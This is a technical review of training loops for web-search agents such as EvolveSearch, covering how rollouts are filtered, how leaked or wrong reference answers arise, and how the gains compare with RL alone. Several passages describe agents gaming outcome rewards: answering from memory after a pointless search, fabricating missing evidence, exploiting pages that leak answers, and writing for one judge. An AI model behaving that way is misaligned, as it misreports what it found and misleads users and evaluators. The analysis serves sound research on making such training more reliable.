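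The hints also carry a risk, because Geng and colleagues make training examples by rewriting each hint as a thought in which the agent corrects itself. If the hint contained an entity's name, the example shows the agent producing that name without evidence. The benefits seem to outweigh this risk so far, since the agent scored 31.9 on the validation questions with the rewritten hints in its training data and 16.7 without them. But those questions come from the same environment, so they may not reveal bad habits that would matter on the open web.

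*SearchGym* (2026) generates the documents as well as the questions. It has about 3,600 documents and more than 41,000 questions, all answerable from those documents. If the facts are invented too, the agent can't already know the answers. But such a small collection hardly resembles the web.

Programmed checks can also be wrong. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent clone 149 websites, with a program for each task that checks whether an agent completed it. In a small human audit, 90% of the tasks were executable, but only 76% of the checking programs judged completion correctly. Most of the errors arose because resetting a site's database changed its randomly generated contents. Rerunning the programs exposed such errors, and doing so is easier than finding out why a judge model was wrong.

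### Right answers without evidence

The most common false positive in a loop like EvolveSearch is probably a correct answer that the agent recalled from memory instead of finding through search. According to the baseline results that Zhang and colleagues cite, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without search correctly answers 48.2% of test questions in TriviaQA, 32.0% in Natural Questions, 27.9% in HotpotQA and 27.3% in 2WikiMultihopQA. The average, weighted by EvolveSearch's training mix, is about 31%. On the questions it can answer without search, the agent can run a pointless search, answer from memory and earn the full reward.

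On a question with two options, an agent that always guesses will be right in about 8 of 16 rollouts. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) measured how often six leading models could answer questions about documents without seeing the documents. On yes/no and other two-option questions, they were right more than half the time, so they must have known some of the answers. A builder can run the same test on the training questions and drop those that the agent often answers correctly without searching.

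Models are less likely to answer harder questions correctly from memory or by luck. In *OpenResearcher* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents. They knew which documents contained the evidence for each answer. About 5% of the correct answers came from rollouts that never opened one of these documents. Search snippets may have supported some of those answers, so 5% is closer to an upper limit on the share that were lucky or remembered than to an estimate of it.

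Unsupported answers can also be common when an agent stops too early. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports an experiment with 64 cases in which the model needed more evidence. In 21 of them, it gave an answer that the visible evidence didn't support, and 11 of these answers were correct. A grader that checked only the answer would have passed all 11, about a fifth of the 54 correct answers. Because the experiment varied the hidden facts so that the same answer could be right or wrong, the proportion of lucky answers may not carry over to ordinary questions. When a controller detected the missing support and requested the evidence, all 64 answers were correct and supported.

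RL can reinforce fabrication when the reward depends only on the final answer. *SOAR* (2026) describes a Search-R1 agent that failed to retrieve a key piece of evidence, made up the missing information and still reached the right answer. An outcome reward scores that rollout as highly as one that reached the same answer from retrieved evidence. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) argues more generally that such rewards favour evidence-based rollouts only to the extent that they produce more right answers. Training can therefore raise accuracy without making the answers better supported.

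Li and colleagues found that, surprisingly, training on rollouts with wrong answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on rollouts from GPT-OSS-120B and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus. It scored 54.8% after training on correct rollouts only, 55.1% on incorrect ones only and 54.5% on both. The failed rollouts apparently still contained useful examples of how to search.

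In another experiment, they removed the evidence documents they had collected from the search collection. The large model still answered 43.8% of the training questions correctly, compared with 56.9% before, presumably from memory or from other documents. But the model trained on the new rollouts scored only 6.4% on BrowseComp-Plus. Together, these results suggest that finding evidence matters more in a training example than ending with the right answer. The results come from a single stage of imitating a stronger model, though. When an agent trains on its own rollouts in a loop, the failed ones contain its own weaknesses, and Geng and colleagues found that, of their filters, the one for correct answers was the most valuable.

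*Search-G1* (2026) suggests two direct tests for evidence. One disables search and checks whether the agent can still answer, which shows whether the search was necessary. The other deletes the retrieved evidence and checks whether the answer changes. Running both tests on every rollout would take a lot of compute, so *Search-G1* trains predictors to estimate the test results from the agent's internal activations, and refreshes the predictors periodically.

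### Wrong references and leaked answers

When a reference answer is wrong, the grader passes answers that repeat the mistake and fails correct ones. The number of wrong references can grow if the training loop also writes its own questions and answers, whereas it stays the same in a fixed, human-made question set.

*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such a loop, called Dr. Zero. One model, the proposer, writes questions and reference answers from source documents, and another, the solver, tries to answer the questions. The proposer earns the most when exactly one of the solver's five attempts matches the reference answer, and nothing when all or none do. If the proposer misreads a document and writes a wrong reference answer, training on that answer makes the solver more likely to repeat the mistake on later questions from the same document. Some of the solver's attempts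 then match further wrong reference answers, and the proposer is rewarded for writing them.

After training, Chen and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to check the saved questions and answers against the source documents. In the first round, the solver's answer matched a wrong reference answer in 0.4% of attempts with a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.3% with a 9-billion-parameter one. By the third round, those rates had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%, and about a quarter of the reference answers were wrong, even though the training loop's own measure of success rose throughout.

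Having the same model answer each question six more times and keeping only consistent answers lowered the final rates only slightly, to 5.7% and 7.2%. It worked better to split the source documents into two halves, train a separate solver on each, and have each solver attempt only questions from the other half. This cut the rates to 3.0% and 3.7% and raised average test accuracy by more than eight points at both model sizes. *SearchMaster* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The judge in EvolveSearch doesn't learn from the rollouts either, so it can't pick up the agent's errors through training, but it will still miss any errors it couldn't detect at the start.

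Live search adds the risk that a page contains both the question and its answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of leakage:

- The search results point to a benchmark's files or to exam websites.
- A page contains the wording or source of the question but not the answer.
- A page contains both the question and the answer.

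One study tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. By the study's count, the agent retrieved the answer along with the question for 0.9% of the questions in MedXpertQA and 24.3% of those in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied. The rates for the other four sets were between 2% and 8%. When the agent found a leaked answer, it usually dropped its earlier reasoning and adopted that answer. It was right on 97.5% of the MedMCQA questions with a leaked answer, compared with 84.4% when the search results only pointed to benchmark-related sites.

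These rates come from test sets, and the medical figures don't measure how common leaks are in training sets. Similar leaks seem likely in HotpotQA and the other sets that EvolveSearch trains on, because they are also public and several years old. In a training loop, the grader would reward the agent for finding the leaked page, and a later round could train it to search for the question's exact wording. Wang and colleagues' detector could help screen rollouts. In the one set where people checked both what it flagged and what it didn't, it found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

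### Live web or offline corpus

Offline search is cheaper when rollouts are long. Li and colleagues made 5.76 million searches to produce about 97,000 rollouts, and they estimate that commercial search services would have charged $5,760 to $28,800 for those searches. Their offline search had no fee per query, though the estimate leaves out the cost of building and running it. EvolveSearch would save less, since a round with 384,000 searches would cost about $400 to $1,900 at the same prices.

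Repeatability is a stronger reason to work offline. On the live web, a query may return different pages next month, so a builder can't tell whether a later round did better because of the agent or because of the search results. An offline corpus removes this source of variation within a project. Scores are still hard to compare between projects because they also depend on the Wikipedia snapshot, the method of splitting pages into passages, the search method and the rules for tool use, as *SimpleWikiSearch* (2026) points out.

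The live web covers more than an offline corpus. If the corpus lacks the necessary evidence, the grader can't distinguish a bad search from an impossible one. Li and colleagues filled the gaps in advance by searching the web for each question together with its reference answer, then adding the resulting 10,000 documents to 15 million ordinary web pages. Such queries are also likely to find pages that leak the answer, so anyone who copies the method should screen the results.

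An offline corpus can still prepare an agent for the live web. Li and colleagues trained a model only on offline rollouts, and with live search it scored 26.3% on BrowseComp and 64.1% on GAIA, compared with 10.6% and 50.5% for an existing model of the same family and size. Their corpus was mostly ordinary web pages, which differ in quality and sometimes contradict one another, so an agent that searches it gets more practice at deciding which pages to trust than one that has only searched Wikipedia.

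## Filtering successful rollouts into a training set

An EvolveSearch round produces 128,000 graded rollouts. The filter keeps 2,000 of them for the next SFT stage and discards the rest, including most of the correct ones.

### The three EvolveSearch rules

Zhang and colleagues apply three rules in order. After the first round, in which the agent attempts 8,000 questions 16 times each, they work as follows:

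1. Keep the rollouts with a reward of at least 0.7. With a judge model as grader, a rollout can earn only 0, 0.5 or 1.0, so this keeps the well-formatted rollouts with correct answers. Any threshold above 0.5 would do the same.
2. For each question, keep only the rollout with the most tool calls. This leaves at most 8,000 rollouts, and fewer if all 16 attempts at some questions failed.
3. Combine the remaining rollouts with those from earlier rounds and keep the 2,000 with the most tool calls.

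Suppose 12 of the 16 rollouts for a question are correct, of which 11 took two searches and one took seven. The second rule keeps the one with seven searches and discards the 11 more direct solutions. The remaining rollout is then compared with rollouts for other questions and will probably be selected, since most questions take about three searches.

The third rule becomes more selective as the pool grows. At most 8,000 rollouts are candidates for the 2,000 places before the second round, and at most 16,000 before the third. If the loop ran for all ten rounds, there would be up to 72,000 candidates before the last one, and the rule would select as few as 3% of them.

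The rules count calls rather than queries, so a rollout that sends five queries in one call ranks below one that sends two queries in successive calls. Many rollouts must also tie, because none can have more than ten searches, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how they break ties.

### Evidence for the rules

To test the filter, Zhang and colleagues trained models with different filtering rules. For each model, they drew 2,000 SFT examples at random and then ran RL on another 8,000 questions. They chart the results and conclude that every rule is essential. The random draw keeps the training sets equal in size, but it also changes the third rule, which normally takes the top 2,000. The test is therefore better evidence for preferring rollouts with several tool calls than for the exact cut-off.

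A second experiment varied the amount of SFT data. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preference for tool calls, fine-tuned on four different numbers of rollouts, and ran the same RL stage on the same 8,000 questions each time:

| SFT rollouts | Average on familiar question sets | Average on unfamiliar question sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 75.6 | 53.3 |
| 8,000 | 75.2 | 52.6 |
| 12,000 | 75.4 | 53.0 |
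| 16,000 | 75.4 | 53.4 |

The scores on familiar sets differ by only 0.4 points. With 2,048 test questions, chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

The third-round EvolveSearch model, which used only 2,000 rollouts chosen by the tool-call rule, scored 76.2 and 53.7. These scores are slightly better than those of all four models in the table, which is some evidence for the rule. But the margins are about a point or less, and the models may have been trained on different RL questions.

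Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves about what the experiment means. When they introduce the third rule, they write that "data quantity is prioritized over quality" and refer to their analysis for support, but in that analysis they conclude that quality is more important than quantity. Both statements remain in the version published in the EMNLP proceedings. The first is probably a slip, since the third rule throws away most of the available data. The experiment doesn't really establish the second either, because it varied only the quantity.

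### Checking answers

The filtering rule with the strongest evidence is to keep only rollouts with correct answers. Geng and colleagues' loop for DeepSearch-World has no RL stage, but it also fine-tunes an agent on its own filtered rollouts. According to a summary on the website HyperAI, without either of their two filters the agent scored 46.4 on SearchQA, a test of question answering with search. Keeping only rollouts with correct answers raised the score by 8.5 points to 54.9. A second filter, which removed correct rollouts that were redundant, inconsistent or poorly aligned with the goal, raised it another 3.3 points to 58.2.

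*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a much larger effect in software engineering. Its developers had GLM-4.6, a later version of GLM-4.5, work through tasks based on real code changes, and then fine-tuned the same model on its own rollouts. GLM-4.6 also served as the judge. It compared each result with the original code change, and the developers discarded rollouts that scored below 0.8 out of 1. They trained models with and without this filter, using 1,181 tasks each time:

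| Model | SWE-bench (real software issues) | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.8% | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on unfiltered rollouts | 9.0% | 20.5% |
| Fine-tuned on filtered rollouts | 61.8% | 42.1% |

The filter prevented a fall from 60.8% to 9.0%, but the gain over the original model was only 1.6 points. The judge also gave written feedback and the agent had up to three chances to improve its work, so the filter did more than select rollouts. The fall seems too large for wrong code alone to explain. Perhaps the unfiltered set included rollouts that broke off early or misused the tools. EvolveSearch's format check should catch some failures of that kind.

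Wrong answers do much less harm when a stronger model wrote the rollouts. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to fix software issues by imitating a stronger agent. The model solved 7.0% of the test tasks before training, 30.9% after training on 5,000 successful rollouts, and 28.5% after training on 5,000 failed ones. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a large model's failed searches were about as useful for training as its successful ones. An agent gains less from imitating its own failed rollouts, because it can already perform the good steps in them.

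### Checking the rest of the rollout

A correct answer can still follow from a bad search. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) therefore selects rollouts with correct answers, then uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check them for shortcuts in the search or the reasoning. EvolveSearch has no such step. Running the check after the other rules would take little compute, because it would cover only about 2,000 rollouts per round instead of 128,000.

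More checking doesn't always help. Aksitov and colleagues manually reviewed the training examples from 500 rollouts and removed about 30% of the examples for faults such as unhelpful queries, empty thoughts and summaries that left out important information. A small PaLM 2 model trained on the remaining examples scored 44.7% on Bamboogle, compared with 47.2% for one trained on all of them.

Aksitov and colleagues suggest two reasons why filtering hurt. The smaller set may have given the model too little practice with the format. Also, each example was a single step, so removing a bad step did not remove it from the history shown in later examples. The second reason could explain why filtering failed to help, but not why it hurt, because the unfiltered set contained the same histories. The difference is also small. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between test runs, and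 the reported scores average ten runs for each model. At most, this is a reason not to remove a third of a small training set for minor faults. EvolveSearch has far more rollouts than it uses, so it could replace any that a quality check rejected.

### How many rollouts per question

EvolveSearch keeps one rollout per question so that a few questions with many successes can't dominate the training set. Aksitov and colleagues tested how much a builder loses by doing this. They took 2,000 questions, trained the small model on one, two or four rollouts for each, and measured its accuracy on Bamboogle:

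| Rollouts | Source of the rollouts | Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per question | first iteration | 17,970 | 54.4% |
| 1 per question | second iteration | 18,007 | 63.4% |
| 2 per question | second iteration | 36,238 | 65.6% |
| 4 per question | second iteration | 72,424 | 65.9% |

A second rollout added 2.2 points, and two more added almost nothing. Rollouts from an improved agent raised accuracy by 9 points with about the same number of examples. These results are stronger evidence than any of the EvolveSearch experiments that the quality of rollouts matters more than their number. However, a large model wrote all the rollouts for the small one to imitate, so the gains may not carry over to an agent that trains on its own rollouts.

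There is less reason to use a second rollout per question in EvolveSearch. Aksitov and colleagues had only 2,000 questions, so they could get more data only by using several rollouts for each. EvolveSearch chooses 2,000 rollouts from up to 8,000 questions in the first round alone, so if it needed more data, it could use more questions before reusing any.

Some agents keep improving with much larger training sets. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an agent that operates a computer on its own successful rollouts. The agent beat the starting model by 2.6 points with 20,000 training samples, 6.8 with 226,000 and 8.1 with a million. Each larger set came from a later round, so better rollouts probably account for part of the increase. Even so, the gain with a million samples shows that EvolveSearch's 2,000 is not a sound general recommendation.

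### The preference for many searches

Favouring rollouts with many tool calls removes those in which the agent ran a single pointless search and answered from memory. It also gives the model examples in which a search fails and the agent tries another. *InfoAgent* supports this preference, reporting that training on short rollouts left agents searching too little on complex tasks.

During EvolveSearch's RL stages, the share of rollouts with at most one tool call fell considerably from round to round. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the rollouts became better and more diverse. The drop is weak evidence of quality, because a model trained on rollouts with many calls will make more calls whether or not they help.

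The preference also favors rollouts with unnecessary searches. Suppose that in 5% of its correct rollouts for a question, the agent makes seven searches where two would have been enough. If it has 12 correct rollouts, the chance that at least one of them contains these extra searches is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If any do, the second rule chooses one of them. A fault in 5% of correct rollouts can therefore appear in nearly half of those the second rule keeps, and the third rule would increase the share further.

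If a successful rollout contains two useful queries and five unnecessary ones, SFT gives all seven the same weight. The next RL stage does little to correct this, because EvolveSearch gives a right answer the same reward after two searches as after seven. Extra searches lower the reward only if they make the agent run out of searches or miss the answer.

Long rollouts also contain fewer examples of stopping relative to searching. A rollout with three searches has three decisions to search and one to answer, while a rollout with nine searches has nine for the same single answer. Xue and colleagues found this balance critical for their computer-use agent, which stopped too early when trained on too many examples of successful stopping and failed to stop when trained on too few. After three rounds, EvolveSearch's agent still made only about three searches on most test questions, so it had not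 developed an obvious problem, but it might after ten rounds of the same selection.

### Which questions the preference selects

The third rule also determines which questions the model trains on. Natural Questions and TriviaQA supply a quarter of EvolveSearch's questions, and one good search is often enough to answer them. If multi-hop questions usually take more searches, they will fill most of the 2,000 places. That may be useful practice, but it gives the model few examples of recognising an easy question and answering it quickly. Questions with vague wording or poor search results will also rank high, because the agent needs many attempts to find anything useful.

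An opposite bias favors questions that the agent usually gets right. At the same 5% rate of wandering, a question with 16 correct rollouts has a 56% chance of at least one long rollout, compared with 5% for a question with a single correct rollout. A hard question that the agent solved once, directly, can therefore lose its place to an easy one that the agent once solved in a roundabout way. This makes the number of tool calls a poor measure of difficulty.

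Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *T-Search*, dealt with such imbalances when selecting training examples for a search agent. They capped the common types and kept the rare useful ones, balancing the set by features such as difficulty and the kind of search required. EvolveSearch could similarly reserve places in its training set for each source of questions, or for rollouts with few searches.

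### The preference for few searches

*SlimSearcher* (2026) selects for question difficulty and solution length separately. It ran an existing agent four times on each question and kept only questions with both successes and failures. A question that the agent solves 50% of the time has an 87.5% chance of passing this filter, compared with 34% for one it solves 90% or 10% of the time. The filter therefore removes most questions that the agent nearly always or nearly never solves. For each remaining question, *SlimSearcher* kept the correct rollout with the lowest combined measure of tool calls and text. *Search-E1* (2026) also favours correct rollouts with fewer searches, but uses them for a different kind of training.

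Choosing the shortest rollout risks selecting one in which the agent answered from memory or by luck. If 5% of correct rollouts are like this, there is a 46% chance that a set of 12 contains at least one, and it will often be the shortest. *SlimSearcher* reduces this risk by removing questions that the agent always gets right, but a correct guess on a difficult question can still pass the filter.

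*SimpleDeepSearcher* (2025) supports choosing questions by difficulty. Its developers removed their filters one at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model that EvolveSearch also uses. Scores on Bamboogle and GAIA fell each time, including without the filter on the number of searches, and fell most without the filter on question difficulty.

EvolveSearch attempts every question 16 times, so the number of successes can serve as a measure of difficulty. A builder could select questions with, for example, two to ten successes and choose a correct rollout of typical length for each. This would avoid the longest rollout, which is likely to include unnecessary steps, and the shortest, which is likely to be a guess. Zhang and colleagues report no run with the shortest or a typical correct rollout, so it is unclear how much their agent gained from the longest ones.

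### Filtering single steps

A rollout with seven searches may contain two good queries and five bad ones. Instead of accepting or rejecting it as a whole, a builder can train on only some of its steps. Slinko and colleagues do this by giving each step $t$ of rollout $i$ a weight $w_{i,t}$ in the SFT loss:

$$L_W=-\sum_i\sum_t w_{i,t}\sum_j\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t,j}\mid \text{everything before it})$$

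Here $a_{i,t,j}$ is the $j$-th token the agent wrote in that step. The weight is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. A harmful step stays in the context, so the model can learn how the agent recovered from it without learning to repeat the mistake. This is the same technique as masking search results, so it needs little new code.

A critic model, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled the steps without knowing whether the rollout had succeeded. Slinko and colleagues then compared four training sets, all from the stronger agent:

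| Training rollouts | Software issues solved |
|---|---|
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| The same 10,000, with harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |
| The same 10,000, with harmful steps masked in all of them | 29.4% |

With masking, adding the failed rollouts improved results slightly instead of hurting them. The gain over using only successful rollouts was 1.3 points, but models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. In a further test with only the failed rollouts and several training runs, masking raised the average from 28.5% to 29.7%. The effect of masking is probably real but modest.

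Masking steps in successful rollouts as well removed the benefit, which is odd because the critic had labelled only 4.1% of those steps harmful. The critic's mistakes may partly explain this. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, it found 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. A step that looks harmful may well have been useful if the rollout succeeded.

Xue and colleagues take the opposite view of successful rollouts and had a judge model mask redundant steps in them. They warn that an agent trained without strict filtering may repeat itself endlessly, for example by clicking on the same spot. They base this on experience from more than a thousand experiments but do not report the effect of masking separately. They also masked different steps from Slinko and colleagues, who left merely unnecessary ones in place. Redundant steps are the more relevant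 problem for EvolveSearch, because its filter selects for long rollouts.

The critic need not be expensive. It cost $660 to label 5,000 software rollouts, or about 13 cents each. At that rate, labelling the 2,000 rollouts that EvolveSearch selects would cost about $260 per round, and probably less because search rollouts are usually much shorter. Labelling all 128,000 would cost about $17,000, so it makes sense to apply the other rules first.

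### Selecting stretches of a search by the evidence they add

*T-Search* avoids relying on a critic's opinion by checking what evidence the agent found. Its agent searches for a while, saves useful passages, writes a summary and then continues with a fresh context. Tsymboi and colleagues cut each rollout at these points and judge every stretch separately. Let $E$ be the passages required to answer the question, $I$ those already saved at the start of the stretch, and $S$ those saved by the end. They keep a stretch that ends with a save only if

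$$|(S\cap E)\setminus I|>0$$

which means that the agent saved at least one required passage it did not have before. If the question requires passages A, B and C and the agent starts with A, then saving B qualifies. Saving only an irrelevant passage D, or running ten more searches without saving anything required, does not. This rule gives credit for persistence only when it leads somewhere.

Tsymboi and colleagues judge the final stretch of a search by how much of the required evidence the agent returns. If the search ends badly, they can discard that stretch and keep the productive parts before it. Filtering by the final result would lose those parts too, and would tilt the training set towards questions the agent already answers well. They also mask invalid tool calls but keep the agent's recovery from them.

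After SFT, the agent found an average of 49.0% of the required evidence, up from 41.5%. It's unclear how much the selection rule contributed to this gain, because Tsymboi and colleagues didn't compare it with filtering whole rollouts, and the examples came from a stronger model, GLM-5.1. The rule also requires a list of the necessary passages for every question. Such a list would be difficult to make for EvolveSearch's live web search, since the same fact may appear on many pages, but an offline corpus with known evidence would work.

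### Rewriting rollouts before training

Filters and masks leave the agent's words unchanged. DeepSearch-World (Geng et al.) also rewrites them, because its agent has help during data collection that it won't have later. The agent receives hints from the environment and keeps structured notes on completed and remaining goals, evidence, and lessons from failures. If the hints appeared unchanged in the training examples, the agent might learn to wait for them, but deleting them would leave sudden changes of direction unexplained.

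Geng and colleagues therefore remove the special prompts and build a new thought for each step:

$$\text{think}_t=P_t\oplus R_t\oplus A_t$$

$P_t$ summarises the progress notes, $R_t$ presents the hint as the agent's own correction, $A_t$ gives the reason for the next action, and $\oplus$ joins the texts. For example, when the search for Baroque crater coordinates fails, the rewritten thought would include the failure and the reason for trying a place named after Rembrandt. The result is an ordinary ReAct rollout that the agent could, in principle, have written without help.

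Removing the rewritten hints lowered the agent's validation score from 31.9 to 16.7. Removing the progress notes as well lowered it further to 14.8, according to HyperAI's summary. It makes sense that the hints matter more, because they add information about recovering from failures, while the notes mostly reorganise information the agent already has.

Xue and colleagues use a related method to prepare their agent's first training examples. They take a sequence of actions known to work and have a model write the reasoning for each action afterwards. This reasoning reads well, but the model writes it with access to the outcome. In a search rollout, it could justify a query with a fact that the agent finds only two searches later, and training on that thought would teach the agent to guess at that point. Anyone who rewrites rollouts should at least check that every name in a thought appears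 in the question or an earlier search result.

Another of their methods avoids some of this risk. They find the critical error in a failed rollout, restore the computer to its state just before it, and sample new attempts until one succeeds. This would be easier for a search agent, because searching doesn't change the web. The builder could cut the rollout off before the bad query and let the agent continue from there. The agent would write the new query without knowing what comes next, and the builder would keep the result only if it passed the usual answer check.

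## Measuring the gain against reinforcement learning alone

By its third round, an EvolveSearch agent has trained on 24,000 RL questions, so it might have improved without any SFT. Separating the two effects requires an RL-only control. EvolveSearch and Search-E1 both include one. The EvolveSearch control, called RLSearch, skips the SFT stage.

They test both agents on the four familiar and three unfamiliar question sets, and the training judge also marks the test answers. Averaged over the seven sets with equal weight, the scores are:

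| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolveSearch | 64.5 | 65.9 | 66.5 |
| RL only | 64.7 | 65.4 | 64.9 |
| Difference before rounding | −0.2 | +0.6 | +1.6 |

These averages are recomputed from the individual scores because one printed average is wrong in both the preprint and the final EMNLP version. Both list an unfamiliar average of 49.5 for a Search-R1 baseline, but its three scores average 40.0. The individual scores are the same in both versions.

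EvolveSearch improved in both later rounds, while the RL-only control improved once and then declined. EvolveSearch finished 1.6 points ahead of the control after the same number of rounds, and 1.2 points ahead of the control's best round, the second. The 1.2-point comparison is fairer to RL, since a builder would keep the earlier checkpoint if scores fell.

The control presumably continued training from round to round, which would give its third-round model about 188 RL updates on 24,000 questions. EvolveSearch restarted from the base model each round, so its third-round model has had about 31 SFT updates and 62 RL updates. Part of its advantage could therefore come from avoiding a long RL run that had started to go wrong, rather than from the saved rollouts.

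A restart without SFT would test this, and the first round is close to one. If the first round was plain RL, then RL on 8,000 questions brought the base model to 64.5 in one run and 64.7 in the other. The third round used the same amount of RL after SFT on 2,000 rollouts and reached 66.5. In that case, starting from the SFT model added about two points, which is reasonable evidence that the saved rollouts helped.

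### Where the 4.7 points come from

The abstract of the EvolveSearch paper gives a much larger figure, an average improvement of 4.7% over the previous best agent. (These are percentage points.) That agent is DeepResearcher, which Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, trained with an F1 reward. Several things changed between it and the third-round EvolveSearch model:

| Agent | Seven-set average | Gain over the row above |
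|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher, F1 reward | 61.8 | – |
| DeepResearcher, judge reward | 63.4 | 1.6 |
| RL-only control, round 1 | 64.7 | 1.3 |
| RL-only control, round 2 | 65.4 | 0.7 |
| EvolveSearch, round 3 | 66.5 | 1.2 |

Only the last row involves the loop, and it accounts for a quarter of the headline gain. The gain over DeepResearcher with the same kind of judge reward is 3.2 points.

Even the first step is hard to interpret. The F1 version's scores come from Zheng and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct presumably graded the rest of the table. Scores from different judges can differ by far more than 1.6 points, so it is unclear how much of that step is due to the better reward.

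The copied scores may also understate how well DeepResearcher's recipe can perform. In a separate experiment with F1 as both the reward and the test metric, Zhang and colleagues list DeepResearcher at 61.2 on familiar sets and 50.8 on unfamiliar ones, compared with F1 averages of 57.6 and 48.9 in Zheng and colleagues' paper. The higher figures presumably come from a new run. If so, rerunning the recipe in a different set-up gained 3.6 points on familiar sets, three times the loop's lead over the best RL-only round.

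An F1 reward is a weak baseline. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter search agent with F1 and exact-match rewards. The F1 version scored lower even on F1 (0.471 against 0.496). A missing answer got the same zero reward as a wrong one, and the agent gradually stopped giving answers. Small penalties for skipping the search or the answer raised the F1 version's score to 0.525. DeepResearcher may not have had this problem, because it received a reward of −1 for output in the wrong format. But Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, also found that a judge reward did much better than F1, so we should expect some improvement over an F1-trained agent even without any loop.

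The second step, from DeepResearcher with a judge reward to the first round of the control, compares two RL-only agents with the same base model and reward judge, yet their scores still differ by 1.3 points. DeepResearcher can open web pages, whereas EvolveSearch and its control see only titles and snippets, and the two systems penalise bad formatting differently. Zhang and colleagues don't say how long they trained the DeepResearcher version. Differences of this kind are as large as the gain from the loop, so a control within the same system is much more informative than somebody else's agent.

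### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

EvolveSearch's lead over RL alone is mostly on familiar question sets. After three rounds, it averages 76.2 on these sets, compared with 73.8 for the RL-only control. On unfamiliar sets, the averages are 53.7 and 53.2.

| Question set | RL only: 1 | 2 | 3 | EvolveSearch: 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
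| TriviaQA | 86.3 | 87.7 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 89.5 |
| HotpotQA | 66.7 | 66.8 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 76.4 | 75.5 | 71.8 | 75.6 | 78.5 | 76.4 |
| Familiar average | 74.5 | 74.9 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 76.2 |
| MuSiQue | 30.4 | 33.5 | 30.8 | 29.3 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Bamboogle | 74.2 | 73.6 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| PopQA | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| Unfamiliar average | 51.6 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 53.6 | 53.7 |

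2WikiMultihopQA accounts for about 40% of EvolveSearch's third-round lead. EvolveSearch finished 4.6 points ahead on this set only because the control fell from 76.4 after one round to 71.8, while EvolveSearch ended at 76.4. The loop therefore avoided a decline here but added no lasting gain. That is useful, but a builder could also have avoided the decline by stopping RL earlier.

The third-round EvolveSearch model scores 50.3 on PopQA, below the control (51.8) and the original DeepResearcher (52.7). Zhang and colleagues' claim that EvolveSearch beats every baseline on all three unfamiliar sets is therefore not true of this model. The second-round model did beat DeepResearcher on PopQA, by 0.1.

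### Scores under other judges

An agent trained against one judge may learn to write answers that this judge likes, in the SFT stage as well as during RL. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues had three other models mark the same agents' answers. The leads below are over DeepResearcher with a judge reward:

| Judge | Familiar: round 3 score | Lead | Unfamiliar: round 3 score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
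| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (training judge) | 76.2 | 3.0 | 53.7 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.4 | 1.3 | 41.6 | 3.6 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 72.7 | 1.7 | 45.3 | 2.8 |
| grok-3 | 75.8 | 1.3 | 49.3 | 3.4 |

On unfamiliar sets, the lead stays at about three points whichever judge grades the answers. On familiar sets, it falls by roughly half when the grading is done by a judge other than the one used in training. The improvement from the first round to the third also shrinks, from 2.0 points under the training judge to between 0.9 and 1.1 under the others.

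Grok-3 scores familiar sets about as leniently as the training judge, so stricter marking doesn't explain the smaller lead there. It gave DeepResearcher a higher score than the training judge did (74.5 against 73.2), but gave EvolveSearch a slightly lower one. Some of the improvement on familiar questions therefore seems specific to the training judge. The judge-trained DeepResearcher could have adapted to that judge too, though perhaps over fewer questions. But if EvolveSearch's lead came only from adapting to the judge, it should have shrunk on unfamiliar sets as well, and it didn't.

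The main weakness of this test is that it has no RL-only rows. The control's 2.4-point deficit on familiar sets has been measured only with the training judge. If it shrank as the lead over DeepResearcher did, it would be a little over one point. But the control was trained with the same judge for as many rounds, so its score might fall just as far, leaving the gap unchanged. Re-marking the control's saved answers would settle this and would need only about 3,200 short judge calls per model for each judge.

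The choice of judge matters even when judges mostly agree. Wan and colleagues used a cheap judge for training and a stronger one for testing. The two judges agreed on 97.62% of verdicts, and a manual check of 100 verdicts also found strong agreement. But the judges disagreed on the remaining 2.4%, which is twice the loop's lead over the best RL-only round. If those disagreements favoured one agent, they could produce a lead of that size.

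### How much of the gap could be chance

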